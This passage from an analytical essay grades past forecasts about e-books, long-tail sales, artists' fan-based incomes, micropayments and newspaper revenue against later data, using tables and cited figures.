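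The comparison with music was also misleading. CDs already needed a player, so a listener who switched to files gave up very little. Readers who switched to e-books gave up a paper book that they could read without a device, lend, or give as a present. They also didn't want to buy two chapters of a book the way listeners wanted two songs from an album. Price affected sales too. PwC had predicted in 2000 that e-books would sell well at a substantial discount to print, but by 2015 the largest publishers had won back control of their e-book prices from Amazon, and many new e-books cost as much as a paperback.

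E-books did replace one kind of print. Sales of mass-market paperbacks, the small cheap ones, fell from $1.14 billion in 2006 to $758 million in 2015. The publishers that report monthly to the Association of American Publishers sold only $85 million of them in 2025, according to its *AAP December 2025 StatShot Report*. Most other print held up. Audiobook downloads, which the forecasts of 2000 hardly mentioned, earned $2.5 billion in 2025, more than e-books.

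### Why the most cautious forecast was closest

Veronis Suhler's forecast did best partly because Broadwater asked what a reader would gain from an e-book. PwC and Andersen reasoned from the number of devices they expected people to own, and nobody yet made a device that many people wanted. Incentives may also have played a part, since consultants can sell more advice to an industry that expects upheaval. Kate Tetler of Simon & Schuster told CBS News in 2002 that nobody working in the industry had really believed the most aggressive forecasts. She said this in hindsight, but it fits the doubts publishers expressed in March 2000.

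The bank also benefited from its short horizon. New products often stay small for four years, so predicting little change by 2003 was fairly safe. If Broadwater had applied the same reasoning to 2012, he would have missed a $3 billion market.

### The marks for e-books

The table also includes Forrester's forecast of publishers' losses and the later forecasts about print. The 2032 date has no row because its author calculated it from current growth and did not offer it as a prediction.

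| Forecast | Horizon | Claim | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veronis Suhler, November 1999 | 4 years, to 2003 | No significant consumer sales | Right | Too vague to score | Right | Right |
| Andersen, March 2000 | 5 years, to 2005 | $2.3 billion and 10% of sales | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right |
| PwC, September 2000 | 4 years, to 2004 | $5.4 billion and 26% of books sold, while spending on print falls 14% | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right |
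| IDC, late 2000 | 4 years, to 2004 | $414 million, with print on demand | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right |
| Forrester, 2000–01 | 5 years, to 2005 | $251 million of e-books for devices | Right | Wrong | Partly right | Right |
| Forrester, 2000–01 | 5 years, to 2005 | $7.8 billion, with custom printing and digital textbooks | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right |
| Forrester, September 2000 | 5 years, to 2005 | Publishers lose $1.5 billion | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
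| Forrester, 2010 | 5 years, to 2015 | Sales of almost $3 billion | Right | Right | Right | Partly right |
| Negroponte, August 2010 | 5 years, to 2015 | Digital books become the dominant form | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Too vague to score |
| Houle, about 2010 | 15 years, to 2025 | E-books are 75% of books sold | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Too vague to score |
| PwC, June 2012 | 4 years, to 2016 | E-books take half of consumer spending | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

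Andersen's forecast narrowly misses the cutoff for timing, and Forrester's $251 million narrowly meets it, because sales reached that level in 2010, a delay factor of exactly 2. IDC's mark for size is the least certain. If print on demand earned more than about $160 million in 2004, IDC's total was within a factor of two and deserves "partly right". Forrester's $7.8 billion is more clearly "wrong", since it would have been about a third of American publishers' total sales in 2005. Forrester's 2010 forecast was good but also lucky, because sales had passed $3 billion before 2015 and were falling by then.

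## Creators' incomes

Forrester forecast in September 2000 that by 2005 musicians would gain $1 billion and authors $1.3 billion, in what it called "a historic transfer of revenues". Others later gave ordinary creators different reasons for hope. Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, argued in 2004 that online shops would shift demand from hits to obscure works. Kevin Kelly, who had also worked at the magazine, argued in 2008 that an artist could make a living from 1,000 devoted fans.

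People often merge three forecasts into the claim that the internet would be good for creators. These are that more people would earn something, that the typical creator would earn more, and that stars would take a smaller share of income. One can come true without the others. Suppose one star earns $55,000 and nine other musicians earn $5,000 each. If 90 amateurs then start earning $10 each, ten times as many people earn something, but the median falls from $5,000 to $10 and the star's share hardly changes.

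### Where Forrester's money went

Forrester expected artists to earn this money by selling directly to fans, and it expected the companies that served them to gain another $2.8 billion. Online sales in 2005 were too small for this. Americans spent about $1.1 billion on digital music that year, including ringtones, so musicians would have needed nearly all of it to match the forecast. E-book sales were $43.8 million on the publishers' revised estimate, about 3% of what Forrester expected authors to gain, and few authors sold printed books without a publisher.

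Musicians did earn more from concerts. According to the trade magazine Pollstar, North American ticket sales rose from about $1.7 billion in 2000 to $3.1 billion in 2005. But ticket sales also pay for venues, crews and promoters, and most of the money went to famous acts. The economist Alan Krueger found that the top 1% of performers took 56% of concert revenue in 2003, up from 26% in 1982. Labels had made most of those performers famous, so their success was not the independence from labels that Forrester had in mind. MIDiA Research estimates that musicians who release their own recordings first earned a combined $1 billion worldwide in a single year around 2020.

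Surveys show a worse trend in authors' incomes. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects copying fees for British writers, has commissioned surveys of their earnings since 2006. Among people who spend at least half their working time writing, median income from writing was £12,330 in the 2006 survey, £11,000 in the next, about £10,500 in 2018 and £7,000 in 2022. After inflation, it fell by about 60%. The share who lived entirely on their writing fell from 40% to 19%.

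In the United States, the Authors Guild found that median income from all writing-related work fell from $10,500 in 2009 to $6,080 in 2017, and was about $5,000 in 2022. These figures are harder to trust because the 2018 survey, which collected the 2017 figure, reached many more self-published and part-time writers, who probably pulled the median down. Full-time authors reported a median of about $20,000 in both 2017 and 2022, so their income fell after inflation.

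Neither set of surveys shows that the internet caused the decline, and the results of both depend on who replies. They also can't show whether authors as a group earn more, because a growing number of occasional writers would lower the median even if total income rose. This problem affects the British figures less because they cover only people who write for most of their working week.

### Anderson's long tail

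Anderson's *The Long Tail* started from the cost of shelf space. A record shop had to sell at least two copies of a CD a year to make it worth stocking, and a cinema had to draw about 1,500 people over two weeks to make a film worth showing. A film with half a million potential fans nationwide could fall short if too few of them lived near any one cinema. An online shop needs only a database entry to list another song, so it can make money from songs that sell a few copies a year.

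Anderson's evidence came from companies that offered large catalogues online. Rhapsody, an early subscription service, had 735,000 tracks, and its customers played each of the top 400,000 at least once a month. A fifth of Netflix's rentals were of films outside its top 3,000, roughly the number a Blockbuster shop carried. Recommendations also helped older titles sell. *Touching the Void*, a mountaineering book that had nearly gone out of print, outsold the newer bestseller *Into Thin Air* by two to one after Amazon began suggesting it to that book's readers.

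Chris Anderson's boldest claim in "The Long Tail" was that the non-hits, added together, make a bigger market than the hits. As evidence, he wrote that more than half of Amazon's book sales came from outside its top 130,000 titles, the number an average Barnes & Noble carried.

The size of a tail depends on how fast sales fall as you go down the list. Economists often describe this with a power law, in which a book's sales equal a constant times its sales rank raised to a negative power:

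sales = C × rank^(−b)

When b is small, sales fall slowly and the tail is fat. If a shop lists N titles, the share of sales that comes from titles ranked below K is approximately:

tail share = (N^(1−b) − K^(1−b)) ÷ (N^(1−b) − 1)

Three economists estimated b, which measures how steeply sales fall with sales rank, at 0.871 for Amazon in 2000. This means that a book ten times further down the list sold about 13% as many copies. If a large bookshop stocked the 100,000 best-selling titles of the 2.3 million in print, the formula implies that the rest made up 39% of Amazon's book sales.

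The same economists checked this in *A Longer Tail?* (Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith, 2009). A large publisher gave them Amazon sales data for 1,598 titles over ten weeks in the summer of 2008. In a sample matched to the old one, the exponent b had fallen to 0.613, so a book ten times further down the list now sold 24% as many copies. But they found that a single power law exaggerates the tail, because sales of very obscure books drop faster than it predicts. Applied to all the 2008 data, the old method put 83% of Amazon's sales in the tail. A better method, which let the slope vary with rank and included weeks when a book sold nothing, gave 36.7%.

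The matched samples suggest that the tail grew, and the small drop from 39% to 36.7% does not contradict this, since the 39% was probably too high. Books ranked below about 15,000 sold more copies in 2008 than books at the same rank in 2000, while the most popular sold fewer. However, the fitted line explained only 31% of the variation in the 2008 sales, compared with 80% in 2000, and all the titles came from one publisher.

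Anderson (2007), in *The beginner's guide to critiquing the Long Tail*, says he had already cut the article's best-known statistic from 57% to 25% in time for his 2006 book, because the original estimate had undercounted the bestsellers. A market of 25% that ordinary shops could not serve is still large, but it is smaller than the market for hits.

### Elberse's data and Anderson's reply

In *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (2008), Anita Elberse, a marketing professor at Harvard Business School, separated two ideas in Anderson's book. The first was that people would buy obscure works once shops could offer them. The second was that tastes would shift toward those works, because people prefer works that suit their own interests, so the tail would grow fatter as well as longer. Elberse accepted much of the first idea but doubted the second.

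Elberse analyzed three months of plays by 60,000 Rhapsody subscribers, who could choose from more than a million tracks. The top 1% of tracks took 32% of plays, and the top 10% took 78%. At Quickflix, an Australian service that rented DVDs by post, the top 10% of titles took 48% of rentals. Elberse and Felix Oberholzer-Gee also examined American home-video sales from 2000 to 2005. The number of titles that sold only a few copies in a given week nearly doubled, but the number that sold none quadrupled. The number of titles that made up the top 10% of sales fell by more than half. In music, artists on small labels gained some share among obscure titles but lost share among popular ones.

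Elberse also found that Quickflix customers who rented at least one of the most obscure films rented 50 films in six months, on average, against 20 for those who rented a popular one. The customers who rented obscure films took more than a third of their rentals from the most popular tenth of films and only 8% from the least popular tenth. They seem to have watched many films of all kinds, and customers in general rated obscure films lower than popular ones. An unknown film-maker therefore can't count on a separate audience that avoids hits.

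Anderson replied that Elberse had measured the wrong thing. SmoothSpan's *Anderson/Elberse Long Tail Debate Reveals a Lot of Internet Subtleties* (2008) contains much of his reply. He defined the head as whatever the largest physical shop stocks, and a typical Wal-Mart carried the equivalent of about 10,000 tracks. By that definition, the head was 1% of Rhapsody's million tracks and took 32% of plays, while the tail took 68%. Measuring the head as a percentage of the catalogue can also mislead when the catalogue grows quickly. Netflix went from 4,000 titles to more than 70,000 between 2000 and 2007, while its top 100 films fell from 27% of rentals to 17%. Those 100 films were 2.5% of the old catalogue but about 0.1% of the new one, so an analyst who looks only at percentages of the catalogue can conclude that demand has become more concentrated.

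According to Boston's *Dialogue Regarding The Long Tail*, Elberse answered that Anderson's definitions of head and tail kept changing. In The Register (2008), Tom Slee made a similar complaint about the whole theory, which he thought had an "Inspirational" version for enthusiasts and a "Modest" one presented to critics. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *Has "The Long Tail" been refuted?* (2008) that bestsellers and obscure works might both be growing at the expense of the middle, which would fit Anderson's main idea.

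Both sides had a point because they were answering different questions. Anderson's definition suits listeners, who gain whenever a song that no local shop stocked becomes available, while Elberse's percentages suit musicians, who have to compete with everything else in the catalogue. Anderson acknowledged in 2007 that the big money was in "aggregation", as at eBay and iTunes, and that doubling a small number "still leaves a pretty small number". He did not forecast that obscure artists would make a living, though many people took his theory as good news for them.

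### 253 million tracks

Luminate's *Year-End Music Report* counted 253 million tracks on streaming services in 2025, about 340 times as many as Rhapsody had in 2004. About 88% of the 253 million had 1,000 streams or fewer in 2025, and about 55 million had none. Anderson's observation that songs found an audience as fast as Rhapsody could add them is no longer true.

Luminate's most quoted figure is that 541,000 tracks, or 0.2% of the total, took 49.4% of streams. Those tracks had between 1 million and 50 million streams each, and about 12,300 others had more. Luminate's counts of tracks in each popularity band imply that these 12,300 took between 19% and 40% of all streams. The two groups, which make up just over 0.2% of tracks, therefore took at least two-thirds of all streams.

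But Anderson's test gives a different impression of the same data. If the head is still Wal-Mart's 10,000 tracks, the tail took between 60% and 81% of streams, compared with Anderson's figure of 68% for Rhapsody. His book used a larger shop of 50,000 tracks. The nearest band in Luminate's data is the 71,000 tracks with more than 10 million streams, and all other tracks took between 37% and 58%. So non-hits may outsell hits in music, depending on the size of the shop used to define a hit.

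Many of the ignored tracks were not made by people hoping to earn a living from them. Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026) reports that Spotify removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in 2025, and that by that November Deezer was receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 34% of its uploads. The 88% figure therefore overstates how many musicians failed. But since early 2024 Spotify has paid nothing for recordings with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year, so most tracks no longer earn their makers anything there.

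### Who earns what on Spotify

Spotify (2026) reported that more than 13,800 artists each generated at least $100,000 on its service in 2025. The table compares several such thresholds over time, using figures from Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026).

| Royalties generated on Spotify | Artists in 2017 | Artists in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1,000 | 91,200 | 303,200 |
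| More than $10,000 | 23,400 | 81,100 |
| More than $100,000 | 4,300 | 13,800 |
| More than $1 million | 460 | 1,540 |
| More than $10 million | 10 | 80 |

Spotify pays these amounts to the owners of the recordings and the songs, and doesn't know how much reaches the artist. If a four-piece band generates $100,000, of which $80,000 is for recordings and $20,000 for songwriting, a label contract with a 20% royalty would give the band $16,000 of the recording money, or $4,000 each. The label may keep even that until it has recovered its advance. A solo artist who releases her own music and writes her own songs would keep most of the $100,000.

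The table is good evidence that more people earn something, but weaker evidence about the typical musician's income. Spotify estimates that 250,000 professional or aspiring professional artists use the service. The 100,000th-highest earner generated about $7,300, so at least 150,000 of them must have generated less. Spotify accounts for roughly 30% of the world's recorded-music revenue, so these artists' recordings might generate about three times what they generate on Spotify, before labels and bandmates take their shares.

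Spotify emphasises that the amount generated by the 100,000th-ranked artist has grown twentyfold from about $350 in 2015, faster than for the tenth-ranked artist. But Spotify was much smaller then, and its growth partly replaced income from CDs and downloads. Ranking 100,000th is also more exclusive than it used to be, because many more people now upload music, and about 13 million have done so at least once.

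The figures don't show whether income has become less concentrated. The number of artists above $10 million grew eightfold, though from only ten, while the numbers at the lower thresholds roughly tripled. Based on the minimum amounts in the table, the 1,540 artists above $1 million received at least a fifth of the $11 billion that Spotify paid out in 2025. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the CD era.

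Carrie Marshall, a musician who writes for TechRadar, explained in *20 years ago, this industry was fighting for survival* (2026) that Spotify divides its royalties by share of total listening, so a subscriber's fee does not go to the artists that subscriber plays. In her view, the music business is doing brilliantly but musicians are not.

### Kelly's 1,000 fans

Kelly did not expect the long tail to help artists. In the original version of *1,000 True Fans* (2008), published on his blog The Technium, he wrote that it brought them heavy competition and "endless downward pressure on prices". He proposed that artists instead rely on a small group of true fans, who would buy anything they made and drive 200 miles to a concert. If 1,000 true fans each spent a day's wages a year, which he put at $100, the artist would take in $100,000. An artist who gained one fan a day would reach 1,000 in about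 three years.

The number of fans an artist needs depends on how much each one spends, as Kelly said. An artist who earns $50 a year from each fan needs 2,000 of them to make $100,000, and a duo that wants $100,000 each needs twice as many fans as a soloist. The fans also have to pay the artist directly. At a typical third of a cent per stream, a fan would have to play an artist's songs 30,000 times a year to generate $100, or about four hours a day.

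The three-year estimate also assumes that no fan ever leaves. If a third of an artist's fans left each year, reaching 1,000 would take about six years at one new fan a day. If half left each year, the total would never exceed 730.

According to TeleRead, the novelist John Scalzi pointed out, among other problems, that true fans may not stay loyal and that artists have to compete for the few people who can afford to spend heavily on one artist. Some of Scalzi's fans paid $250 for a special edition of one of his books, but most of that money went to other people. As a rough measure of the competition, paying $100,000 to each of Spotify's 250,000 professional or aspiring artists would take $25 billion a year, nearly four-fifths of what the recorded-music industry now earns.

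Kelly also argued in a later version of the essay that a work appealing to one person in a million has 7,000 potential fans worldwide. The artist would need one in seven of them to find the work and pay $100 a year, and many of them live in countries where $100 is a lot of money.

Fourteen years after the essay, Dave Karpf objected in *The Hollow Core of Kevin Kelly's "Thousand True Fans" Theory* that new intermediaries had replaced the old ones. Apple took 30% of each sale, and recommendation software pushed listeners towards hits. A self-employed American also pays about 15% in extra payroll taxes and buys her own health insurance. Inflation raised the income target from $100,000 in 2008 to about $150,000 in 2025, so an artist whose fans still spend $100 each now needs 1,500 of them.

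### What working artists told Kelly

Kelly looked for people who lived off true fans and published what he found in The Technium's *The Case Against 1000 True Fans* (2008), though it weakened his case. He obtained full figures from seven artists and partial ones from about two dozen. Very few made their whole living from true fans, and those who did sold expensive things such as paintings. Many more earned part of their income this way. They told him that looking after fans took a lot of time and that many artists didn't want to do it.

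Jaron Lanier, a musician and virtual-reality pioneer, searched for musicians who had built a career online without help from the old system and earned enough to raise a child. He told Kelly he had found none. Kelly bet that there might be three but could not name them.

Robert Rich, an ambient musician, gave the most detailed account in a letter that Kelly published on The Technium as *The Reality of Depending on True Fans*. Rich had about 600 true fans and another 2,000 serious listeners. Selling 1,000 copies of an album at a profit of $5 to $10 each brought in at most $10,000 for a year's work. A tour of 20 concerts, with Rich driving himself and sleeping on couches, brought in about $10,000 more. He earned the rest of his income by licensing his recordings for films and samples and by engineering other people's albums, and estimated that he made about as much as a garbage collector.

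Rich earned far less than Kelly's $100 from each fan, and he gained fans only about as fast as he lost them. He often spent half the day answering email. He also thought he owed many of his fans to the labels that had once promoted his work. Yet with that existing audience, he earned more by selling to 1,000 people directly than he had when a label sold 20,000 to 50,000 copies.

### Fan payments since 2008

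Companies have since built the payment systems that Kelly wanted. By the time he revised his essay, Kickstarter had raised $2.5 billion for more than 100,000 projects, and successful projects averaged 241 backers. That is about $100 per backer, the sum Kelly had in mind. But the average project raised only about $25,000, much of which the creator must spend on production, and many of the projects were gadgets or games from small companies.

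Monthly payments are closer to a salary. In *1,000 true fans*, Timothy B. Lee (2024) wrote that paying subscribers had made his newsletter, *Understanding AI*, financially viable, and he credited Kelly's essay with describing this kind of career. However, Lee had already made his name at established publications, and Lanier had found the same pattern among musicians.

Individual successes don't show what creators typically earn, and platforms rarely publish what all their creators earn. A 2021 leak from Twitch, a live-streaming service, gave an unusually full picture. The *Wall Street Journal* found that the top 1% of streamers had received more than half of the $889 million paid out that year. OnlyFans, best known for pornography, paid creators about $5.8 billion in the year to November 2024. It had 4.6 million creator accounts, so the average was about $1,250, and if earnings are as uneven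 as on Twitch, the typical creator received much less.

### The marks for creators' incomes

Kelly has two rows, one for his essay and one for the more cautious forecast he made after hearing from artists. Anderson also has two, because his forecasts about the tail's growth and its size relative to the hits had different outcomes.

| Forecast | Horizon | Claim | Direction | Size | Timing | Mechanism |
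|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, September 2000 | 5 years, to 2005 | Musicians gain $1 billion by going independent | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right |
| Forrester, September 2000 | 5 years, to 2005 | Authors gain $1.3 billion in the same way | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Anderson, October 2004 | None given | People buy more and more works that ordinary shops don't stock | Right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Right |
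| Anderson, 2004–06 | None given | Niche works together outsell the hits | Partly right | Partly right | Too vague to score | Partly right |
| Kelly, March 2008 | None given | A solo artist can live on about 1,000 fans who each pay $100 a year | Partly right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Partly right |
| Kelly, April 2008 | None given | More artists live at least partly on direct payments as the cost of handling them falls | Right | Too vague to score | Too vague to score | Right |

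Forrester's forecasts are marked generously for direction. Many musicians and authors now sell without a label or publisher, but there is no sign that either group gained what labels and publishers lost. The forecast about authors is marked "wrong" for mechanism because self-publishing grew through Amazon's shop, and file sharing had little to do with it.

Anderson's grade for size is based on book sales. If "bigger than the hits" means at least half of sales, the 36.7% estimate for Amazon is just over a quarter below that threshold. Music sales might support a grade of "right", but only using the smaller of his two shops. Kelly gets no grade for size because he allowed that his number might be wrong by a factor of ten, so almost any evidence from artists who make a living this way would fit it.

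## Payment for online news

Kelly thought an artist could live on 1,000 people who each paid $100 a year. Few people want to keep news, and forecasters in the 1990s expected news sites to collect much smaller payments. In January 1998 Jakob Nielsen, a web usability engineer, forecast that readers would pay about a cent a page. Clay Shirky replied in December 2000 that they never would. Esther Dyson had written in 1995 that advertising would cover most of the cost.

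### A cent a page

In "The Case for Micropayments", Nielsen argued that subscriptions make people pay for a whole site when they want one page, so visitors who follow a link from elsewhere leave, and that advertising slows readers down and earns little. He preferred small charges per page, and wrote that "users should not worry about a cent per page" (quoted in Low End Mac). He expected most sites that were not funded by ordinary product sales to charge this way "in less than two years" (quoted in Lesk, 2004, *Micropayments*). Negroponte said in 1998 that an "extraordinary movement" towards micropayment systems would come within a year.

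The obvious obstacle was the cost of processing small payments. According to IEEE's *Micropayments*, card networks charge a fixed fee of 20 to 30 cents on each payment, so a shop loses money on a five-cent sale. According to DSHR's Blog (2021), Digital Equipment Corporation's Millicent system let customers make an occasional large payment to a broker in exchange for digital tokens they could spend a little at a time, so the card fee applied only to the large payment.

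Few sites or customers took up any of these systems, and Lesk summed up the whole episode as "not much happened". *Micropayments and the Future of the Web* (1998) reports that DigiCash, a pioneer of the field, filed for bankruptcy in November 1998 after years of trying to persuade businesses. By December 2001 Nielsen himself did not expect a mature service in 2002, according to tins' *Jakob Nielsen on Micropayments* (2001). The same blogger credited him with correctly predicting the end of free, advertising-funded websites, an easy mistake to make just after the dot-com crash had cut advertising budgets.

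### Shirky's objection

Shirky thought better engineering would not make micropayments work. Evhead's *case against micropayments* (2000) quotes his claim that these systems had failed "because they are a bad idea". In the passage quoted by Technology Liberation Front (2006), he argued that every purchase, however small, makes the buyer ask whether the item is worth the price. He said people approve a payment without thinking only when the price is zero, whereas advocates wanted a price large enough to matter to the seller but too small for the buyer to think about.

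If a reader values her time at $15 an hour and takes five seconds to decide whether a page is worth a cent, those five seconds are worth about two cents, twice the price of the page. Cutting the price to a tenth of a cent doesn't help, because deciding still takes her just as long. With a subscription she decides once and then reads as much as she likes. Shirky therefore expected publishers to keep selling articles in bundles, selling subscriptions, or getting somebody else, usually an advertiser, to pay.

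The computer scientist Nick Szabo had already called this burden a "mental transaction cost" in *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs*. Odlyzko (2003), in *The case against micropayments*, used similar reasoning to reach a more cautious forecast, that micropayments would take far longer to spread than people expected and would probably play only a minor role in the economy. A columnist in ClickZ's *Past Is No Prologue for Micropayments* answered Shirky with a list of famous people who had been wrong about cars, aeroplanes and radio, a reply that could be used to defend any forecast.

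Apple's music shop was a better objection, because it showed that people will make a decision over 99 cents. *The Nuts and Bolts of Micropayments* (2017), a survey of the technology, describes two waves of failed systems, in the late 1990s and the 2000s, but adds that large numbers of people now make small payments for online content, for example on iTunes. Mitchell had already reported in *In Online World, Pocket Change Is Not Easily Spent* (August 2007) that micropayments had arrived, though not in the form their advocates expected. However, a song's price of 99 cents is about a hundred times Nielsen's price. People who buy a song have also usually heard it and get to keep it, whereas readers can't tell what an article is worth until they have read it, and by then they have no reason to pay.

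Two later schemes tested Shirky's explanation more directly. Blendle, a Dutch company that opened in 2014, sold single newspaper and magazine articles, mostly for less than a euro, and refunded readers who disliked an article. It dropped single sales in 2019 in favour of a monthly subscription, as Shirky would have expected. Flattr removed the decision about price. Techdirt's *Error 402* (2024) explains that its users set a monthly sum and clicked a button on pages they liked, so that $5 spread over 100 clicks gave each site five cents, less fees. Flattr didn't catch on much beyond blogs. The effort of deciding about money can't be the reason, because users had already set their monthly sum. Payment was voluntary and the pages were free. Shirky probably explained part of the failure, and the supply of free substitutes, which Dyson had stressed in 1994, explains much of the rest.

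### Charging machines

In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, began testing a system that lets a site set a price per request for AI companies' crawlers. These programs fetch web pages to train the companies' models or to answer users' questions. A crawler that does not agree to pay gets error 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved for such a purpose in the 1990s but which hardly anyone had used.

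Shirky's argument about people's anxiety over small payments doesn't apply to crawlers, because the company that runs a crawler can set a maximum price once and let the program accept or refuse each page.

It is much less clear that these payments would cover the cost of journalism. An article that costs $500 to report and write would need 50,000 paid requests at a cent each to break even. A popular story could attract 50,000 human readers, but an AI company needs to fetch it only once for training. If 20 companies each fetched it ten times, the publisher would collect $2. The publisher would earn more if crawlers fetched the page again for every user who asked about the subject, or if it could charge more than a cent, though a crawler can often find the same facts on another site. Large publishers have mostly preferred to sell AI companies licences for a lump sum. News Corp's 2024 agreement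 with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Such deals are closer to subscriptions than to the small per-page payments Nielsen had in mind.

### Advertising pays, for a while

In a *Wired* passage in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Dyson expected publishers to pay reporters and editors as before and to sell their work cheaply "in conjunction with advertising that covers most costs". American newspapers already worked this way, earning $36.1 billion from advertising and $9.7 billion from readers in 1995, so Dyson was predicting that this arrangement would continue online.

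Most publishers agreed with her for more than a decade. In 2005, *The New York Times* began charging about $50 a year to read its columnists online. It dropped the charge in 2007, when it had 227,000 subscribers, because it expected to earn more from advertising on a free site. It began charging again in 2011.

The table's figures are in billions of dollars and come from *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (Barthel, 2023). Pew estimated the figures for years after 2012 from the accounts of a few publicly traded companies.

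| Year | Advertising | Circulation | Advertising's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 36.1 | 9.7 | 79% |
| 2000 | 48.7 | 10.5 | 82% |
| 2005 | 49.4 | 10.7 | 82% |
| 2009 | 27.6 | 10.1 | 73% |
| 2015 | 20.4 | 10.9 | 65% |
| 2020 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 46% |
| 2022 | 9.8 | 11.6 | 46% |

Newspaper advertising peaked in 2005 and fell by 44% in four years. For later years there are only estimates from the advertising trade. WPP Media put newspaper advertising at $8.2 billion in 2025 and forecast $7.8 billion for 2026, according to Dudley (2026). The 2025 figure is 83% below the peak, or about 90% after inflation, although the two series may not count exactly the same things. Estimates for print alone differ widely. WPP's figures imply about $1.1 billion in 2025, while MediaVillage's *Audio Steadies, Print Declines, and Out-of-Home Surges* gives $5.1 billion.

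Readers paid newspapers slightly more in 2022 than in 2005, before adjusting for inflation. Newspapers' annual revenue fell by about $39 billion over the same period, entirely because advertisers spent less.

### Where the advertisers went

Newspapers lost classified advertising first. These short notices for jobs, houses and used cars earned them $19.6 billion in 2000, two-fifths of their advertising income, but less than $5 billion in 2012. A searchable website does this job better than a column of small print, and Craigslist charged nothing for most of its notices. Wikipedia's *Decline of newspapers* cites research that Craigslist cost the industry $5.4 billion between 2000 and 2007, and that papers exposed to it raised their subscription prices and earned less from their other advertising. Spread over those years, the loss is under 2% of advertising revenue, so Craigslist was one cause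 among many. Specialist sites for jobs, cars and property took more, and a recession hit all three markets in 2008. Department stores, once large buyers of full-page advertisements, had also been merging, which had little to do with the internet.

Newspapers won little new advertising online. According to LION Publishers' *Newspapers miss out on huge growth in digital ad revenue* (2015), their digital advertising revenue rose only from $3.2 billion to $3.5 billion between 2007 and 2014. Total American online advertising grew from about $21 billion to about $50 billion over the same years, so the papers' share fell from 15% to 7%. Worldwide, companies that exist only online, such as Google and Meta, were on course to take 73% of all advertising revenue in 2025, according to Mumbrella's *‘Traditional media owners to struggle’ amid more economic uncertainty*. Branding in Asia's *Global Newsbrand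 Ad Spend Declines as Advertisers Increasingly Favor User-Generated Content* reports a projection that news brands would receive $32.3 billion in advertising that year, a third less than in 2019.

In 1995, a car dealer advertised in the local paper because local people read it. A dealer can now advertise to people within 20 miles who search for a used Toyota, without needing news stories to attract them. The tailored advertising that Dyson foresaw depends on detailed knowledge of each person, and the platforms had far more of it than any newspaper.

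### Subscriptions at a few titles

Pew Research Center found that newspapers' circulation revenue passed their advertising revenue for the first time in 2020. Much of the growth in paying readers went to *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Among papers that report to the industry's auditor, weekday circulation fell from 34.7 million in 2016 to 20.9 million in 2022. When Barthel adds those two papers' digital subscribers, most of whom the auditor doesn't count, circulation rises instead. The *Times* had more than 12 million subscribers by late 2025, many of whom pay partly for its games, recipes and sports coverage.

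Local papers have not had the same success. Fewer than one in five Americans pays for any news, according to surveys cited in Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), and most of those who do probably want only one subscription. This is consistent with Shirky's argument, which implies that readers will make a single decision to buy a large bundle. Axios' *The micropayments mirage* (2021) finds that newsletter writers and podcasters also mostly sell subscriptions rather than single items.

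### The newsroom jobs

Newspapers employed about 71,000 reporters, editors and photographers in 2008 and fewer than 31,000 in 2020, according to the Pew figures in Must Read Alaska's *Newspaper newsrooms have shed 57% jobs since 2008*. Newsroom employment at news organisations that began online grew from 7,400 to about 18,000. This growth replaced about a quarter of the 40,000 lost newspaper jobs, though TheWrap's *US Newsroom Staffing Has Dropped 26% in 12 Years, Research Shows* says it made up for much of the loss. Total American newsroom employment, including television and radio, fell from about 114,000 to about 85,000.

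Later counts use other methods. Northern Public Radio's *As newspapers close across the U.S., study finds Illinois is hard hit* (2024) reports that the number of newspaper journalists has fallen 60% since 2005, citing a report by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. The school's researchers said in Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) that newspaper employment was still declining.

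It would be easy to read these numbers as a story about the internet doing reporters' work for them. The revenue figures suggest otherwise. Newspapers' income from advertising and circulation fell by 57% between 2008 and 2020, and their newsroom jobs fell by 57% too. The exact match is a coincidence, but jobs and money clearly went down together. People still wanted what the reporters produced, since average monthly visitors to the websites of the 50 largest papers rose from 8.2 million in late 2014 to 13.9 million in late 2020. (They fell back to 8.8 million by 2022.)

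Weekday newspaper circulation peaked in 1984 and had fallen by ten million copies by 2005, but advertising revenue more than doubled over those years, outpacing inflation. A paper could lose readers slowly and still make money as long as local advertisers had no better place to advertise. Once they did, papers had to cut costs, and reporters were one of the larger costs that were easy to cut.

Other newspaper jobs disappeared even faster. Axios' *Most U.S. counties have little to no local news sources* (2024) reports a 73% fall in all newspaper employment since 2005, compared with the 60% fall for journalists. Online publishing made some of those jobs unnecessary, since a website needs no press operators or delivery drivers. Some of reporters' work also became redundant, such as compiling television listings and share prices, but nobody else took over covering county board meetings.

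About 5,400 newspapers remained in the United States in 2026, 40% fewer than in 2004. The number of counties with no local source of news grew from just over 150 in 2005 to 212 in 2025, according to Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025). It rose to 238 in 2026, about one county in 13. Owners of small papers faced falling revenue that year and a rise of nearly 18% in the price of newsprint. Some 300 new outlets, most of them online, have opened in five years, but 170 closed between July 2025 and August 2026. A surviving paper may not cover much. *The Southern Illinoisan*, for example, has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

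### Meyer's straight line

Philip Meyer, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, published the best-known projection of newspapers' decline in *The Vanishing Newspaper* (2004). He used survey figures for the share of American adults who read a newspaper every day, which fell from about seven in ten in the early 1970s to about four in ten in 2002. A straight line through those figures reaches zero in 2043.

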